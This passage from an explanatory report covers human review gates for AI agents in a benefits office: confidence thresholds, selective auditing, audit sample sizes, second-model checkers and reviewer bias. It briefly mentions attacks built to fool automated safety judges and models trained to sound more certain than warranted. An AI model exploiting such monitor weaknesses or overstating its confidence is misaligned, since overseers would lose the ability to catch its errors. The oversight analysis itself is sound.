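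The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that past and future cases could have arrived in any order with equal probability, which means that future cases must resemble past ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested what happens when they don't, using a conformal filter that removes doubtful claims from a model's answers. The filter no longer worked reliably when it was set with claims from a different source. Some scoring methods held up, but they made the filter much less powerful. For a benefits office, a recession or a change in the rules could suddenly break the assumption.

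### Testing the threshold on new cases

A threshold that looks safe on the cases used to choose it may fail on others, because the office chose it partly for results that were due to chance. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It is also the source of the comparison between two agents that needed review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases. The researchers gave 16 agents 750 questions about patients' medical records and used each agent's stated confidence as the gate. They chose thresholds on half the cases and tested them unchanged on the other half. A threshold passed only if the lower end of its 95% confidence range met the target.

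Of the thresholds that only just met the target on the first half, 46% passed on the second, compared with 95% of those chosen to meet a target five percentage points higher. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, 10.9%, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was above the 76% target, but it failed because the lower end of its range was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five different confidence values, and no threshold short of reviewing everything met the target.

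The AUROCs for how well each agent's confidence separated correct from incorrect results ranged from 0.56 to 0.71. They were almost uncorrelated with the agents' accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues also assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right, so no threshold could have raised overall reliability above 90%.

They recommend repeating the test whenever the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the office can recalculate the threshold from the existing records.

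### A threshold that moves

Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold as errors are found. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose a gate that reviews every output below a confidence threshold and spot-checks a random share of the rest. They aim to keep the share of errors that escape review at a chosen level.

Suppose the office accepts that 10% of errors will escape review, and spot-checks 5% of the confident outputs. Each error found in a spot check represents about 20 confident errors, so the office raises the confidence threshold by 17 units, which sends many more cases to staff for review. For each error found in ordinary review, the office lowers the threshold by 0.1 units. When these adjustments balance, about 10% of errors are escaping.

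This method works with any score and doesn't require future cases to resemble past ones. A useless score only increases the number of reviews needed. At worst, the office could hold escaped errors to 10% by reviewing a random 90% of its cases.

However, the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. If one unit is 0.1 on the confidence scale, the expected share of errors that escape can differ from the target by up to 30/*n*, where *n* is the expected number of errors. That margin is six percentage points with 500 errors but 60 points with 50, which is too wide to be useful. A variant limits unreviewed errors as a share of all outputs. Its margin is 30 divided by the number of outputs, or 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 outputs. Both versions assume that the auditor is always right.

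In one test, GPT-5.4 judged whether a chatbot had refused an unsafe request eight times per response, and the share of votes for "refused" served as the confidence score. The gate used this score to select responses for a person to check. On one set of 7,040 responses, the share of unsafe responses that escaped human review was close to the target. On a second set, which included attacks designed to fool automated judges, it was slightly above the target for two of the three versions tested.

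### Audit samples

The most direct way to find out how many released outputs are wrong is to check a random sample of them. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives the 95% upper bound:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 checks find no errors, they support the claim that the error rate is below 1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that an office needs 2,995 error-free checks to support a claim of "below 0.1%". Statisticians call this the rule of three. The classic reference is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical journal article "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", which *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites.

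A sample of 300 would reveal the problem with the gate in the opening example. At an error rate of 2.7%, the sample would contain about eight errors, and the chance of finding none is about one in 4,000. Finding eight would give an upper bound of 4.8%. But even a good gate, with a true error rate of 0.5%, has only a 22% chance of showing no errors in 300 checks, so an office that wants to show a rate below 1% should plan for a larger sample that allows for a few errors.

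The calculation assumes that the office fixed the sample size in advance and that the cases are independent. If the true error rate is 1%, an office that audits 300 cases every month has a 45% chance of at least one clean result in a year, and reporting only that month would mislead people. Cases that share a possible cause of error also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If 100 of the 300 claimants work for the same employer, for example, the agent may misread that employer's payslips in all 100 cases or in none of them.

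As with the labels for a probe, an audit is only useful if the auditor has evidence that the agent didn't have.

### Review triggered by stakes

Some decisions are too serious to release at any level of confidence. If an error costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the cost rule gives a threshold of 99.9%. It takes about 3,000 checks with no errors found to support an error rate of 0.1%, so an office that makes fewer than 3,000 such decisions a year would do less work by reviewing them all. This justifies AWS's rule that every denial goes to a caseworker, whatever the score.

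A rule based on stakes also catches confident errors, because it doesn't use the model's uncertainty. For agents, it naturally belongs just before an action that is hard to undo, such as sending a letter or changing a database. The reviewer can then approve or reject the action without interrupting the earlier steps, where corrections can spoil runs that would have succeeded. Chatrath and colleagues also suggest a separate limit on the chance of a severe error, since an overall error rate counts a misspelt name and a wrongful denial equally.

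The number of cases also matters. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) gives the example of an office whose staff can review 600 cases a day and stop 85% of the failures in the cases they review. At 300 cases a day, the expected losses are tolerable without any review. At 1,644 cases a day, the office has to stop three-quarters of the failures, which would take 1,451 reviews of randomly chosen cases a day. Its existing staff would be enough only if an automated check flagged at least 88% of the failures while flagging no more than 600 cases a day.

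### A second model as checker

A second model can catch some errors that the first one repeats, either through its own answers or through a cross-model probe. But the office has to measure the checker on the errors that the gate missed. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the 300 detectable errors in the opening example and 20% of the 200 self-consistent ones. It would catch 62% of all 500 errors, but only 38% of the 240 that the gate released (54 of the 60 detectable errors and 36 of the 180 self-consistent ones). *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* also measures the second stage only on what escaped the first.

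*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies systems in which one model writes an answer and another scores it. If the score is below a threshold, the first model tries again, and after a set number of failed attempts the case goes to an expert. Allowing more attempts means more answers are released, but some may pass only because the second model scored them wrongly. Raising the threshold doesn't always lower the error rate, because it can change which answer gets released.

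The method uses a trial to choose the threshold and the number of attempts. Experts mark the answers that the system would have released, and a statistical test approves a rule only if there is strong evidence that its error rate is below the limit. Testing many rules requires more evidence, because one of them may look safe by luck. For a limit of 5% at 95% confidence, a single rule needs 59 checked answers with no errors. If the office tests 20 rules and weights them equally, the first to pass needs 117.

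On questions about financial reports, the share of answers this method released rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts marked more answers, while the error rate among released answers stayed at about 1.2%. Simpler rules, which released an answer when the checker's scores were consistently high, either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. The guarantee holds only while both models and the mix of tasks stay the same.

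Cho and Sun also proved that running the models more often can't replace the experts' judgements. Two systems can produce identical answers and scores even if only one has an acceptable error rate, and only someone who knows the right answers can tell them apart. The number of judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit, so the office needs about four times as many if the true rate is one percentage point below the limit instead of two.

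### What reviewers see

How a system displays confidence affects how carefully people check its work. According to Steyvers and Peters, people rely heavily on phrases such as "I'm not sure", so an answer without them can seem more trustworthy than it is. Models seldom use such phrases, possibly because developers train them on human preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that sound certain. Steyvers and Peters also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues as evidence that superficial features, even an answer's length, can influence readers, and they expect people without expertise in the subject to be the most susceptible.

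Hiding the model's confidence from reviewers matters most in the audit sample, which the office uses to search for confident errors. An auditor who sees "confidence: 0.97" beside a draft, or who knows that the gate released it, may look less closely. The office can hide the score until the auditor has decided, and mix audited cases with flagged ones so the auditor can't tell them apart. It can also plant a few cases with known errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. These planted cases matter more as the model improves, because reviewers who find one error in 50 cases have little reason to stay alert.

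### Counterparts of the lineup safeguards

Hiding the score from an auditor resembles keeping the suspect's identity from the officer who runs a lineup. The other pristine conditions also suggest precautions for models, though some have only a partial counterpart and one has none:

| Lineup safeguard | Counterpart for a model | How close is it? |
|---|---|---|
| One suspect among at least five fillers | None for live cases | Planted errors test the reviewers but can't expose a mistake in a real case. |
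| The suspect does not stand out | Prompts that don't hint at an answer, and options in random order | Partial. The case file itself may point to the wrong answer. |
| The witness hears that the culprit may not be there | Permission to answer "the file doesn't settle this" | Partial. Training may still favour a guess. |
| The officer does not know who the suspect is | A checker that doesn't see the first model's answer, and an auditor who doesn't see the score | Close, if the checker and auditor work separately. |
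| The witness states a level of confidence at once | A record of the score for the first answer, before any feedback or revision | Close for the record, but training has already shaped the score. |

The lack of fillers is the most serious gap. In Ayala's experiment, fillers immediately exposed most of the confident witnesses' errors, but nothing marks an incorrect income figure from a claims agent as impossible. An audit can estimate the number of such errors, but it can't identify the ones outside its sample.

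Training may also have rewarded confident guesses before an office first uses the model. Recording the model's first score protects that score from later influence in the conversation, but the office can't recover the score the model would have given before that training.
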